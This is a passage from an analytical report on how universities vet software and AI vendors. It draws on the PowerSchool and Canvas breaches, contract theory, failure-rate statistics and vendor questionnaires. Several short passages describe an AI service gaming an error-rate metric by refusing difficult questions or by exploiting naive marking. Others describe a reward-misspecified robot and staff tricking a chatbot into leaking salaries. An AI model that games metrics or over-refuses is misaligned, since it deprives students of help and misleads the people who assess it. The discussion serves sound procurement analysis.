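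Even the regulators did not learn everything they wanted to know. Ontario IPC thought the published CrowdStrike report lacked critical information about the root cause, and PowerSchool replied that it had no further report it could share without giving up legal privilege. PowerSchool also changed its description of the worker whose login was stolen. It first called this person a former contractor, then a former subcontractor, and explained that the person had still been working there during the attack only after seeing a draft of the report. The investigator would not confirm this as fact. The worker's status matters because a login that still works after someone has left is a different fault from a login stolen from a current worker. A university reviewer with a questionnaire would have had little chance of settling a question that a commissioner's office could not.

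### Who was accountable

Both commissioners held the schools responsible. The Alberta law in force at the time treated a contractor as an employee of the public body that hired it. PowerSchool objected to being called an employee, but the Alberta commissioner pointed out that public bodies could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing the work. So although the schools had acted reasonably in relying on the agreements, they had still broken the law, because PowerSchool's safeguards fell short and most of the schools had no adequate policies for supervising vendors. In the commissioner's view, the schools had to do more than sign a contract. They also had to make sure that the safeguards existed and worked, and that the vendor kept them up until the contract ended.

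One school objected that the commissioner had promised a standard of reasonableness and then applied hindsight. Others said they could do little. PowerSchool has about 18,000 customers, and each is too small to change its terms. One school wrote that it lacked the technical capacity and legal authority to inspect a vendor's systems, so it relied on contracts and on certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Another said that large boards had no other product that could send the province the data it required.

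The commissioner largely accepted this description, and recommended that the Alberta government buy such software on the schools' behalf and pay for an organisation to evaluate products and monitor vendors throughout their contracts. These recommendations seem sensible, but they also imply that many schools could not have met the standard on their own. A large university with a security team is better placed to meet it, though it too may be unable to audit a vendor between renewals.

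The Ontario schools had also made matters worse. Some boards had kept student records far longer than they needed, in one case back to 1965, and five had entered social insurance numbers without authorisation. A vendor's mistakes cannot expose data that a school has deleted or never collected, and this is one safeguard the buyer controls completely.

Weak supervision of vendors predates the PowerSchool case. Ontario IPC's *IPC concludes investigation into school board’s use of cloud-based data service* describes the York Region District School Board's use of Edsby, a product for recording attendance. There too the contract was reasonable, but the board had done too little to check that the vendor met its security obligations. York Region was later one of the 20 boards in the PowerSchool case. Newfoundland and Labrador's commissioner published a report on the PowerSchool breach in May 2026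 and acknowledged that the work in Ontario, British Columbia and Saskatchewan had informed the findings (Newfoundland and Labrador OIPC, *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001*, 2026). The provincial reports on PowerSchool are therefore not entirely independent, and they all concern a single vendor.

### The Canvas breach

The attack on Instructure's Canvas affected universities directly. Instructure detected an intruder on 29 April 2026 and cut off access. On 7 May the attackers, the ShinyHunters group, put extortion messages on the Canvas login pages of about 330 institutions. Help Net Security's *Instructure took a risky approach to recover stolen Canvas data* reports that Instructure later traced both incidents to a vulnerability in Free-For-Teacher, a free version of Canvas for individual teachers. The flaw involved support tickets, according to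 The Hacker News' *Instructure Reaches Ransom Agreement* (2026).

As with PowerSchool, the attackers got in through something other than the product customers had bought. A university reviewing its paid version of Canvas would have had little reason to ask about a free version for other people. It's not clear whether any of Instructure's auditors had examined the free version, so it's too early to call this a second case of an audit with the wrong scope.

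The scale of the Canvas breach is also uncertain. The widely quoted figure of 275 million people comes from the attackers' threat, as OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data stolen from the Canvas* (2026) reports. Help Net Security gives 275 million as the number of records, which may differ from the number of people. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse attributes nearly 80% of the 343 million people affected by breaches in the first half of 2026 to Canvas, so its total seems to rest largely on the same figure.

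Instructure's chief executive, quoted in EDUCAUSE Review's *How Higher Education Is Responding to the Canvas LMS Incident* (2026), said the stolen data included usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolments and messages. Scroxton (2026), in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*, found that the breach affected more than 150 UK institutions but that the damage there appeared limited.

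In late May, Instructure sent customers a technical description of the stolen data, but Portland State University's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) says it contained nothing new and meaningful about the affected records. According to the University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026), it was September before Instructure supplied data confirming that the breach involved Canvas messages from 2019 to May 2026. A contract that requires prompt notice may get a university a quick email, but the facts it needs to warn particular students can take months longer.

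On 11 May Instructure announced an agreement under which the attackers returned the data, gave the company "digital confirmation of data destruction", and promised not to extort its customers, according to Claims Journal's *Canvas Parent Reaches Deal With Hackers Behind Recent Breach* (2026). Instructure did not disclose whether it had paid. In a fact sheet for customers, it acknowledged that there is "never complete certainty" in dealing with criminals.

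The PowerSchool breach had already shown that an attacker's promise to delete stolen data may be unreliable. PowerSchool paid its attacker in about January 2025, but that May the school boards of Toronto and Peel, among others, received new ransom demands over the same data. People from the attackers' group then showed PowerSchool a video of the data being deleted and blamed the new demands on a member who had gone rogue. A video of one copy being deleted can't prove that no other copies exist. Ontario's IPC advises schools to assume that a thief still has the data unless they have clear evidence otherwise. By October 2026, the University of Melbourne understood that its Canvas data was not public, but that does not prove that the attackers destroyed it.

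### Three ways an attestation fails

An attestation can mislead a buyer because it is false, covers the wrong systems, or is out of date. A reviewer has to check for each of these problems in a different way.

An attestation is false if the assessor never did the tests it describes, or reports results that the tests did not produce. In March 2026, Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security attestations, was accused of giving customers near-identical SOC 2 reports. Delve denied the allegations, which alone do not prove that any report was false.

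Some similarity between SOC 2 reports is innocent, because they all use the same criteria and much of the same formal wording. The system descriptions, tests and exceptions should differ, because companies run different systems and make different mistakes. A reviewer with only one report cannot detect this kind of copying. A university that holds reports from several hundred vendors could compare those from the same source. It could also ask the accounting firm named on a report to confirm that the firm issued it. Neither step takes long, though a firm that skipped audit work would presumably still confirm its own report.

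PowerSchool's SOC 2 report is a clear example of an attestation with the wrong scope, because the accountants weren't asked to test the portal. Nobody has suggested that they misreported what they did test. This kind of failure is probably harder to spot than it sounds, because the report looks thorough and the buyer may never have heard of the missing system. The best defence is to get the vendor to list every system and every group of staff that can reach the buyer's data, and to compare that list with the scope of the report.

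An attestation goes out of date when the vendor changes the system after the assessor has tested it. Suppose an accountant tests a vendor's login system in June and the vendor replaces it in July. The June findings are still accurate, but they describe a system no longer in use.

PowerSchool is only a partial example of this. The Ontario boards were still relying on a 2022 certification when the attack came in December 2024, and the period covered by the latest SOC 2 report had ended several weeks before the first suspicious login. But the portal had long lacked a second check, so a new report with the same scope would have missed that fault too.

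PowerSchool's ISO 27001 audit doesn't fit any of the three. Nothing suggests that it was false, and the auditor had finished it only six months before the attack. Alberta OIPC appears to have concluded that this audit also excluded the portal, although PowerSchool had told it that the portal was covered. Ontario IPC obtained the audit report and found that it apparently did cover the portal. The auditor had recorded no failures to meet the standard.

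The most likely explanation is the wording of the standard, which requires "secure authentication" in line with the organisation's own access policy but does not mention a second login check. PowerSchool's policy required a second check only on systems that could support one, and required written approval for an exception in some other cases. An auditor who compared the portal with that policy could have passed it. This is a guess, because Ontario IPC does not give the auditor's reasoning. If it is right, a school would have needed to read PowerSchool's access policy as well as its certificate. The office now recommends that the boards do so.

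## Which promises about an AI service can be checked and enforced

PowerSchool's customers had little chance of checking its promises, but an inspector with access to the company could have checked them. An inspector can find out in a few minutes whether a support portal requires a second login step. A promise that an AI assistant will give correct advice is harder to check, even for an inspector who can open every file, because the assistant doesn't produce an answer until a student asks a question. Economists have studied a more general version of this problem since the 1980s, and their work helps distinguish the promises a university can rely on from the ones it can't.

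### Why contracts leave things out

A complete contract would set out what each side must do in every possible situation. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his published Nobel lecture, points out that real contracts are ambiguous, badly worded and missing important things. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, explain that contracts fall short of completeness because listing all the relevant possibilities is often impracticable.

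Hart's main example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and the two companies can't tell in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and since the contract doesn't mention ash, the mine may be entitled to supply it. The plant can renegotiate, but it has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Hart uses the term "residual control right" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Here the mine's owner has that right, and the plant could have obtained it by buying the mine.

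With an AI service, the vendor and the model provider hold most of these rights. Unless the contract restricts them, they choose the model, the instructions and the timing of updates. A university could instead run an openly available model on its own machines, much as a power plant can buy the mine that supplies it. The university would then control the updates but would also have to do them.

A longer contract doesn't necessarily help. Hart describes American private prison contracts that cover food, hygiene, health care and education in detail. He and two colleagues argued in 1997 that these contracts still left large gaps on the use of force by guards and the quality of staff, so a company could save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching its contract. An AI contract could be just as thorough about encryption and insurance but not cover the quality of the answers,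 which would let the vendor save money by switching to a cheaper model.

Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a court. A court can enforce a promise only if the breach is verifiable. For example, a university's academic advisers may be sure that an AI assistant has got worse since the autumn, and the vendor's engineers may privately agree, but the university may still be unable to prove it to a judge.

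Some economists doubt that this obstacle is as serious as it looks. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that the parties could write a game into the contract to draw out the truth. In Hart's version, the mine reports its costs and the plant may challenge the figure. If the plant does, the mine pays a large fine and must say whether it would sell at a price halfway between their two figures. A mine that had exaggerated its costs would accept, which proves the plant right. An honest mine would refuse, because it would lose money at that price, and the plant would then pay a fine too. So the mine does best to report honestly.

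Hart and Moore (1999) acknowledged in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* that critics had attacked the theory for lacking rigorous foundations, and they built a model to supply them. Hart later wrote that he was not very comfortable with the assumptions this required, and that economists still had no widely agreed theory of incomplete contracts. But he knew of no real contract that used a game like Maskin and Tirole's. This last point is probably the one that matters to a university's purchasing office, because the contracts it signs depend on evidence that an outsider would accept.

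### Applying the theory to AI

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this theory to how developers design AI systems, rather than how customers buy them. They argue that reward functions, the numerical scores developers use to specify what a system should achieve, are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't think of everything, adding detail takes effort, and nobody knows how to express some goals in a form that a system can learn from.

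In one example, a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because the reward takes no account of vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. In effect, her contract has an implied term about breakages.

When a university buys an AI assistant, the vendor is like the hired person. It is run by people who can foresee that a court may read unwritten duties into the contract. The model is closer to the robot. It is not a party to the contract, and the vendor has to turn its own promises into instructions and filters, which will have gaps of the kind Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. A vendor can therefore make a promise in good faith, try hard to keep it, and still sell an assistant that breaks it. The owner of the coal mine, by contrast, could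 have supplied low-ash coal at any time.

The robot is also a crude stand-in for current language models, which have learned many human conventions from their training text. A model asked for a classmate's grades may well refuse without being instructed to, but the university would still need to know how often it refuses.

### Four questions to ask about a promise

A reviewer can ask four questions about any promise in a contract. Could the university tell if the vendor broke it? Could an outsider verify the breach? If the promise holds at one review, is it likely to hold until the next? Does the vendor control the outcome? The table applies these questions to five promises a university might want from an advising assistant's vendor.

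| Promise | Could the university observe a breach? | Could an outsider verify it? | Does it stay true between reviews? | Does the vendor control the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the data | Partly. It can test the connection but not the vendor's storage | Yes, by inspecting each system that holds data | Usually, until someone changes a setting or adds a system | Yes on its own systems, and only by contract on the provider's |
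| Delete the data when the contract ends | Rarely, and mostly by luck | An auditor can find a leftover copy but can't prove that none exists | Yes, if the deletion was complete | Mostly, though subprocessors may hold copies |
| Never train a model on the data | Almost never | Only with access to the training records | Only while settings and terms stay the same | Only if the model provider cooperates |
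| Answer accurately | Single errors, yes. The error rate, only by sampling | Yes, if both sides agreed on a test | Not reliably, since the model, instructions or documents may change | Partly. The provider supplies the model and the university supplies documents |
| Never reveal one student's record to another | Only if someone reports it or searches the logs | A particular leak, yes. That no leak will ever happen, no | Not if it depends on the model's behaviour | Fully only if the software keeps other students' records from the model |

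A promise to encrypt data is the easiest to check because encryption is a safeguard the vendor applies in a limited number of places. An inspector with a complete list of where the vendor keeps data can look at each one.

Promises about deletion and training also concern what the vendor does with data, but checking them means confirming that something is absent. The Alberta school division discovered its undeleted records only because its old login still worked. A ban on training is even harder to check, because the assistant would look the same to the university whether or not its data had been used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "no-train" clause with audit rights. The audit rights would help only if they covered the model provider, because the vendor may have no access to the provider's training records.

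Accuracy and confidentiality between students are promises about behaviour. An inspector cannot test every question students might ask, in every wording, and can only try some and infer how the service would answer the rest. A vendor can sometimes replace a promise about behaviour with one about a safeguard. If the vendor's software fetches only the record of the student who has logged in, the model has no other student's record to reveal, and an inspector can check the software. The university should ask for such a safeguard where it can, but nothing similar is available for accuracy.

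### Writing a behaviour promise as a rate

A vendor can promise that an assistant will rarely make mistakes, but it can't sensibly promise that the assistant will never make one. A court can enforce a promise of rare mistakes only if the contract specifies where the test questions come from, what counts as a mistake, who marks the answers, and how many answers the two sides will test.

Suppose that the testers run n tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05, which gives:

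p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for more than about 30 tests it is close to 3/n. Medical researchers use the same shortcut for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases of a side effect in a trial doesn't show that the treatment never causes it. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the formula to software that controls a simulated robot and finds that, at a looser 90% confidence level, about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5%.

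After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If students hold 40,000 conversations with the assistant in a year, up to about 400 could still go wrong. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't show this.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests an AI system must pass without a failure to show that its failure rate is below a given level. It takes 299 tests for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow four failures in the university's 40,000 conversations. A single failure during testing raises the number of tests needed for 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

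Kaur also argues that critics are wrong to dismiss clean results altogether. A system that fails 1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing all of 520 tests, so a clean run is good evidence against such a high failure rate. But a system that fails once in 10,000 answers would pass them all about 95% of the time.

Whether tests like these are practical depends on how rare the failure has to be and who can recognise it. If an adviser takes two minutes to mark each answer, 300 answers take ten hours and 30,000 take a thousand hours, or about six months of full-time work. Testing for leaks takes less work, because the testers can invent a student with an unusual name and have software search the answers for it. The search would miss a leak that described the student without using the name.

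For ordinary advice, a university might accept a contract that allows an error rate of 2%. If the two sides mark 1,000 randomly chosen answers, the vendor can show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% only if there are no more than 12 errors, and the university can show with the same confidence that it is above 2% only if there are nearly 30. Between those numbers neither side can prove its case, so the contract also has to settle who wins when the result is unclear. It could simply make the number of errors in the sample the legal test, though chance would then sometimes decide the result.

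### What the calculation assumes

The formula applies only to independent tests, but testers often write many versions of the same question. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 tests would be worth about 8,800 independent ones. The bound would then be roughly 1 in 2,900 instead of 1 in 10,000. Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate.

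Testers also have to decide what to count. Kaur gives the example of a report on Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which was tested on 328 prompts with five responses to each. The company reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, although responses are what users receive. A contract that promised "fewer than 1% errors" would be similarly ambiguous unless it specified whether the percentage referred to questions or answers.

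Test questions must also resemble the ones users really ask. Kaur compared two public sets of test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Some difference is expected because the test prompts are deliberately hostile, but a clean result on one kind of question doesn't rule out frequent failures on another. A university can do better by drawing its questions from the assistant's logs or, before launch, from old emails to advisers. These questions still wouldn't cover a student deliberately trying to get at someone else's record, because that student will look for whichever question works.

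Finally, the bound applies only to the system the testers used. If the provider later updates the model or the vendor edits its instructions, the result strictly no longer applies, and the university has to decide whether to pay for the tests again.

Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted response, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the model's behavior over up to a thousand times as many queries. This is a promising way to find problems that a small trial would miss, but a forecast is weaker than a guaranteed limit, and they designed the method for model developers. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt will satisfy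 a stated rule. The researchers demonstrated it on five models that anyone can download. The program explores the model's possible outputs and their probabilities, which a university that buys a finished assistant usually cannot see.

### Paying for results

Once the two sides have agreed on a measured rate, they can tie payment to it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives a reason to do so, which is that a supplier has more opportunity to cut quality as customers come to depend on its AI service. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, explain that a customer might not notice because they can't see which model produced an answer. Answers also vary by chance, so a run of bad ones could be due to bad luck or a cheaper model.

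Simple payment rules can give a supplier more reason to use a cheaper, less reliable model. If a customer pays a fee for each success and leaves after the first one, the supplier earns one fee whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model that reaches a success at the lowest cost. Velasevic and colleagues cite test results for two Anthropic models. The more expensive one succeeded 61% of the time, and the cheaper one succeeded 50% of the time at less than a third of the cost per task. The cheaper model would need two attempts on average instead of 1.6, but would still cost the supplier far less. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the supplier then earns nothing whatever it does.

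Velasevic and colleagues propose basing payments on a running statistical test of whether the results so far look like they came from the promised model or the cheaper one. This gives the supplier an incentive to deliver the promised model no matter when the customer leaves. They tried the design on simulated data and existing test results, so it remains to be seen whether a purchasing office could use it. Early exit is also less of a problem for universities, whose contracts typically run for several years, than for customers who can cancel a subscription at any time.

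I think the things a university doesn't measure are a bigger problem.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a finding by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. A teacher paid by test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. A vendor paid for a low error rate could have its assistant refuse every difficult question and refer the student to a human adviser who is fully booked. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* adds that if the marking is naive, a vendor may be able to raise its score without improving the model. The university could measure refusals too, but it would have to foresee each trick of this kind, and contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything.

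### Ordinary software has unlisted faults too

A sceptic could reply that none of this is special to AI. Universities have for decades bought payroll programs with bugs that nobody listed in the contract. Testing ordinary software has limits too. In a NASA Langley Research Center paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of life-critical software because doing so would take far too much testing. Contracts deal with unlisted faults through service levels, warranties and liability, which attach a consequence to a failure without requiring anyone to predict its cause.

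A promise about an AI service can be enforced without knowing why the service failed, provided someone can measure the failure cheaply. A service level of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, whatever the cause, and an automatic monitor can record every minute. A university can enforce an accuracy rate in a similar way if it can accept errors in one or two answers out of a hundred and will pay to have the answers marked. If the vendor has agreed to cover the cost of disclosures, it owes the same amount for a proven leak whether a bug or a model revealed the record.

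Warranties carry over less well. A software vendor typically promises that its product will work as documented and that it will correct any faults. If a payroll program miscalculates overtime, an engineer can usually reproduce the error, correct the code, and confirm that the same input now gives the right result. An AI assistant that overlooks a prerequisite may get it right on the next attempt, and its documentation probably warns that answers can contain mistakes. The vendor can add an instruction about prerequisites, but this may change the answers to other questions, so the vendor would need to rerun the tests.

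Liability depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the vendor. A student who drops chemistry on bad advice may not discover the problem until a year later, and the vendor can blame the university's catalogue, the provider's model or the way the student worded the question. Hundreds of students might each lose too little to make a claim worthwhile. A small vendor may also be unable to pay a large claim, whatever the contract says. Payment cannot make a disclosed health record private again, so the university should put more weight on keeping such records out of the assistant's reach than on negotiating compensation.

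## What AI questionnaires ask and how vendors answer

Before a university can hold a vendor to an error rate, it needs to know roughly what the rate is now. Universities learn much of what they know about a product from questionnaires, and in recent years several organisations have written AI questions for vendors, mostly about safeguards. When US state and local governments asked vendors for measured results, more than half of the vendors gave none.

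### The AI questions in the HECVAT

SaltyCloud counts 32 questions on AI in version 4 of the HECVAT. A vendor has to answer them only if it declares that its product uses AI or will within 12 months. There is one set of extra questions for products built on a language model and another for products that use other kinds of machine learning, such as a program that predicts which students will drop out.

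The 12-month window suits a form that vendors complete once a year. If vendors declared all their plans, universities would hear about new AI features before they arrived. But many vendors are vague about what they intend to add, according to HECVAT Pro's *Large Language Model (LLM) Implementation Plans*, part of a website that explains the form question by question.

The table sets out the main subjects, and what a university still wouldn't know after a satisfactory answer.

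| Subject | What the vendor has to disclose | What the university still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whether it has AI policies and a method for managing AI risks, and trains the staff responsible | Whether staff follow the policies |
| Training data | Where the data came from, and how the vendor licensed and checked it | How the data affects answers to different groups of students |
| Customer input | Whether users' questions and uploads influence the model | Whether the answer is true |
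| Logging | Whether it records the AI's activity in enough detail to investigate an incident | How many of the recorded answers are wrong |
| Disabling AI | Whether customers can switch the AI features off | Whether the rest of the product works without them |
| Human review | Whether a person must approve sensitive or high-impact actions | How many mistakes that person catches |
| Tool limits | Whether it restricts which tools the model can use, and how many one request can set off | How often the model misuses a tool it is allowed to use |

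The question about disabling AI covers a problem the city employees had when they struggled to switch off features in software they needed. A vendor's "yes" may not be enough, because according to HECVAT Pro, switching off the AI in some products breaks their main functions.

SaltyCloud groups the questions under 22 headings, not counting the opening description of what the AI does. Twenty concern policies, suppliers, data handling or safeguards. The other two cover measuring AI risks and validating language models. A vendor could answer either with test results or with just a description of its process, so none of the 22 clearly requires a measured result such as an error rate. The count is approximate because SaltyCloud paraphrases the questions and one heading may cover several.

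It makes sense to leave error rates out, because a vendor fills in one HECVAT for all its customers and no single error rate would be right for every campus. But vendors could still report some results that matter to every customer, such as how often testers tricked the product into ignoring its instructions.

The nearest question on the form, which HECVAT Pro's *ML Model Defense Mechanisms* lists as critical, is whether the vendor has built defences against deceptive input. A vendor whose defences stop 99% of attacks and one whose defences stop 20% can both answer "yes", and both get the same credit unless a reviewer intervenes. Vendors must explain their answer either way, so a reviewer can send the form back and ask for test results in the explanation.

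The default scoring may also surprise some universities. In version 4.1.0, the question about human review has the maximum weight of 10 (HECVAT Pro, *Human Oversight for AI Actions*). The question about whether customers' data influences the model has a weight of 5 (HECVAT Pro, *User Data Training & Model Influence*), though this is one of the things university reviewers most often check. A vendor that trains its model on student data could therefore still get a good overall score, so a university that would never accept this should mark the question as non-negotiable.

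### Forms from other organisations

The ACLU (2025), an American civil liberties organisation, has its AI vendors mark each item yes, no or not applicable and name the evidence behind the answer. A reviewer can then request that evidence, but the vendor judges whether its own testing and documents are adequate.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that writes security guidance for online services, has an AI questionnaire based on its AI Controls Matrix, a long list of safeguards. The group publishes separate guidelines for model providers, for companies that build products on their models, and for customers. This division suits small vendors that pay to use another company's model, because it makes clear which company is responsible for what.

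The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to check whether an audit's scope explicitly includes the AI functions. A similar check at PowerSchool might have exposed that the support portal was missing from the audit's scope. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to get the provider's audit report and look for gaps that matter to their own use. Both are good ways to find out what an auditor examined, but neither necessarily shows how often the product gives a wrong answer.

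The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) comes closer to asking for results in its *Guide to Evaluating Vendors on AI Capabilities and Offerings* (2025). The guide is for medical schools and residency programmes considering AI tools to help select applicants. One of its questions is which methods and measures the vendor uses to make sure a language model's output is accurate. School staff then rate the vendor from 1 to 3 on each of six principles.

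The detailed checklist behind those ratings mostly rewards effort. The top answer on reliability is that the vendor "demonstrates thorough understanding" of the subject, and the top answer on bias testing is that it runs large tests every academic year. A vendor with a biased tool could qualify for both if it had tested the tool thoroughly. The overall rating for bias does require clear evidence of protection, but the staff decide what counts.

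Adding up the ratings can also hide a low rating on one principle. In AAMC's sample table, which uses invented numbers, the vendor with the lowest possible rating for data privacy has the highest total. AAMC cautions that the ratings are an aid to discussion. A school that uses the totals anyway should probably set a minimum rating for each principle first.

### Purdue's sample answers

Purdue University in Indiana asks vendors for much more detail. Its Data Ethics Committee reviews proposed uses of AI with information that vendors supply on the *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire*. Three of the 18 questions are about performance and safety, and vendors can also report measured results under a question about bias. Purdue prints an example of a weak answer and a strong one below every question.

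Comparing weak and strong answers is often useful. In a weak answer about human involvement, the vendor says it maintains "a human-in-the-loop approach". In a strong answer, the vendor explains that the "Send" button stays disabled until a staff member has edited the draft email and ticked a box marked "Reviewed". An inspector could check that button in a minute, although not how carefully the staff member read the draft. In another strong answer, the vendor admits that a tool regularly confused the ancestries of Asian students, so its developers switched off every recommendation that relied heavily on national origin. A reviewer can understand that fault and check the remedy.

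Several of the strong answers could only have come from the university. In one, the director of admissions is responsible for all decisions, and in another, supervisors audit 10% of the emails that staff send. Such answers are odd in a form for vendors, but a product's users control some of its most important safeguards. A reviewer should confirm that the office concerned has agreed to do the work.

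The strong answers about measured behaviour are less convincing. In the one on safety, staff tried ten times to trick a chatbot into revealing confidential salaries, and the chatbot failed twice. The team then changed its instructions to fix the problem before release. Ten tries are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, because two failures are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

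There is no mention of a second round of tests. If the staff had tried ten more times and the chatbot had revealed nothing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 26% by the formula for a clean run of tests, above the 20% they saw at first. If the new instructions had made no difference and the true rate were still 20%, the chatbot would have about an 11% chance of passing all ten tests.

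The staff would also need different tricks for the second round, because the new instructions might block only the tricks they had already tried. Removing the chatbot's access to the salaries would be simpler.

Purdue's strong answer on bias has a similar weakness. The team checked 100 interactions with a technical support chatbot and found no significant difference between questions in standard and nonstandard English. Suppose the questions were split evenly between the two, and the chatbot's true error rate was 10% for standard English and 20% for nonstandard English. The team would find, on average, five errors in one group and ten in the other, a difference the usual statistical test would not count as significant. The test would detect the doubled error rate only about three times in ten. To detect it four times in five, the team would need about 200 questions of each kind.

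The strong answer on performance describes a trial in which the AI summarised 50 past meetings and staff rated its accuracy at 4.5 out of 5. An average can hide serious failures. On a scale from 1 to 5, six summaries could have received the lowest mark and the average would still round to 4.5 if the other 44 were perfect. A reviewer should ask how many summaries contained an error that mattered.

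In another example, the system pauses automatically if its error rate exceeds 5% in a week. The rate appears to count only responses that users flag. If so, it misses wrong answers that students don't recognise as wrong.

Even so, Purdue's form is the most useful of those described here, because a reviewer can do this sort of arithmetic only when a vendor supplies numbers, and not with an answer like "We test for fairness." The committee could learn more from the numbers by asking how the testers chose and marked the questions, and which version of the product they used. Purdue's strong answer on updates does cover versions, since the team freezes the current one until a new model passes a test.

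Purdue also lets vendors that don't yet have a formal procedure describe the one they plan. This is fair to new companies, but it lets a vendor complete the form without reporting any results.

### Ready-made answers

Sample answers also show vendors what reviewers like to read, so a vendor could copy the style of Purdue's strong answers without running the tests. Other companies publish similar text for vendors to adapt. Wolfia's *What human oversight exists for AI-driven decisions?* offers a reply in which a person approves all AI output before it takes effect or leaves the system. Wolfia tells vendors to replace every claim with what is true of their own product, but a reviewer can't tell from the form whether they did.

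UMass asks vendors to complete a HECVAT before anyone requests it, because this speeds up the contract. Vendors therefore answer the AI questions before they know what the university wants the product to do. This matters more for a statement about accuracy than for a description of encryption.

EDUCAUSE's webinar for reviewers, *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (August 2026), covered using AI to find gaps in vendors' answers and draft follow-up questions. According to the announcement, some professionals doubt AI's reliability. AI could probably catch vague or contradictory answers, but not an invented test result.

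### What vendors told state and local governments

The best evidence of how vendors respond to questions about performance comes from the AI FactSheet, a form that US state and local governments use. It belongs to the GovAI Coalition, which these governments founded in 2023 and which has since grown to more than 600 public bodies. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions, including which performance measures the vendor uses and how the product currently scores on them. Vendors have to complete one to join the coalition. The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete and leaves each government to judge their quality.

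For *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, where 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means specific information. They then settled their disagreements. They report high initial agreement but give no figure.

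Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning a 3. They did much worse on training data, where 22 earned a 1, ten a 2, and seven a 3. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another claimed "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe almost any AI product.

On evaluation, 21 vendors gave no performance results at all. Eighteen of them mentioned a measure but supplied no number. No vendor earned a 3, which required an account of the testing method as well as the results. (The study gives the number of vendors with the lowest evaluation score as 22 in one place and 21 in another, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

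The figures that vendors did give were hard to interpret. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. It was unusually candid about missing its target, but it didn't explain how it had tested the product either. None of the vendors reported results on a public test set, so a buyer couldn't compare their figures.

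Some vendors instead reported business results, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time staff spent writing reports. A buyer may reasonably want to know this, but time saved doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

A high score on this scale means that a vendor was open, not that its product is good. For example, the developer of one writing tool scored 3 for training data because it clearly stated that it trains the tool on anonymised text from free accounts. That answer should worry a university whose staff use free accounts without approval.

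### Why vendors held back

The researchers also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Only one of the nine worked for a company with more than 50 people, so the vendor views are mostly those of small companies.

Many vendors regarded the FactSheet as an advertisement. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed FactSheets, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors who see the FactSheet this way have little reason to list the cases in which their product fails. Some buyers also didn't want technical detail. A finance specialist in a city government cared only about how a product solved the problem.

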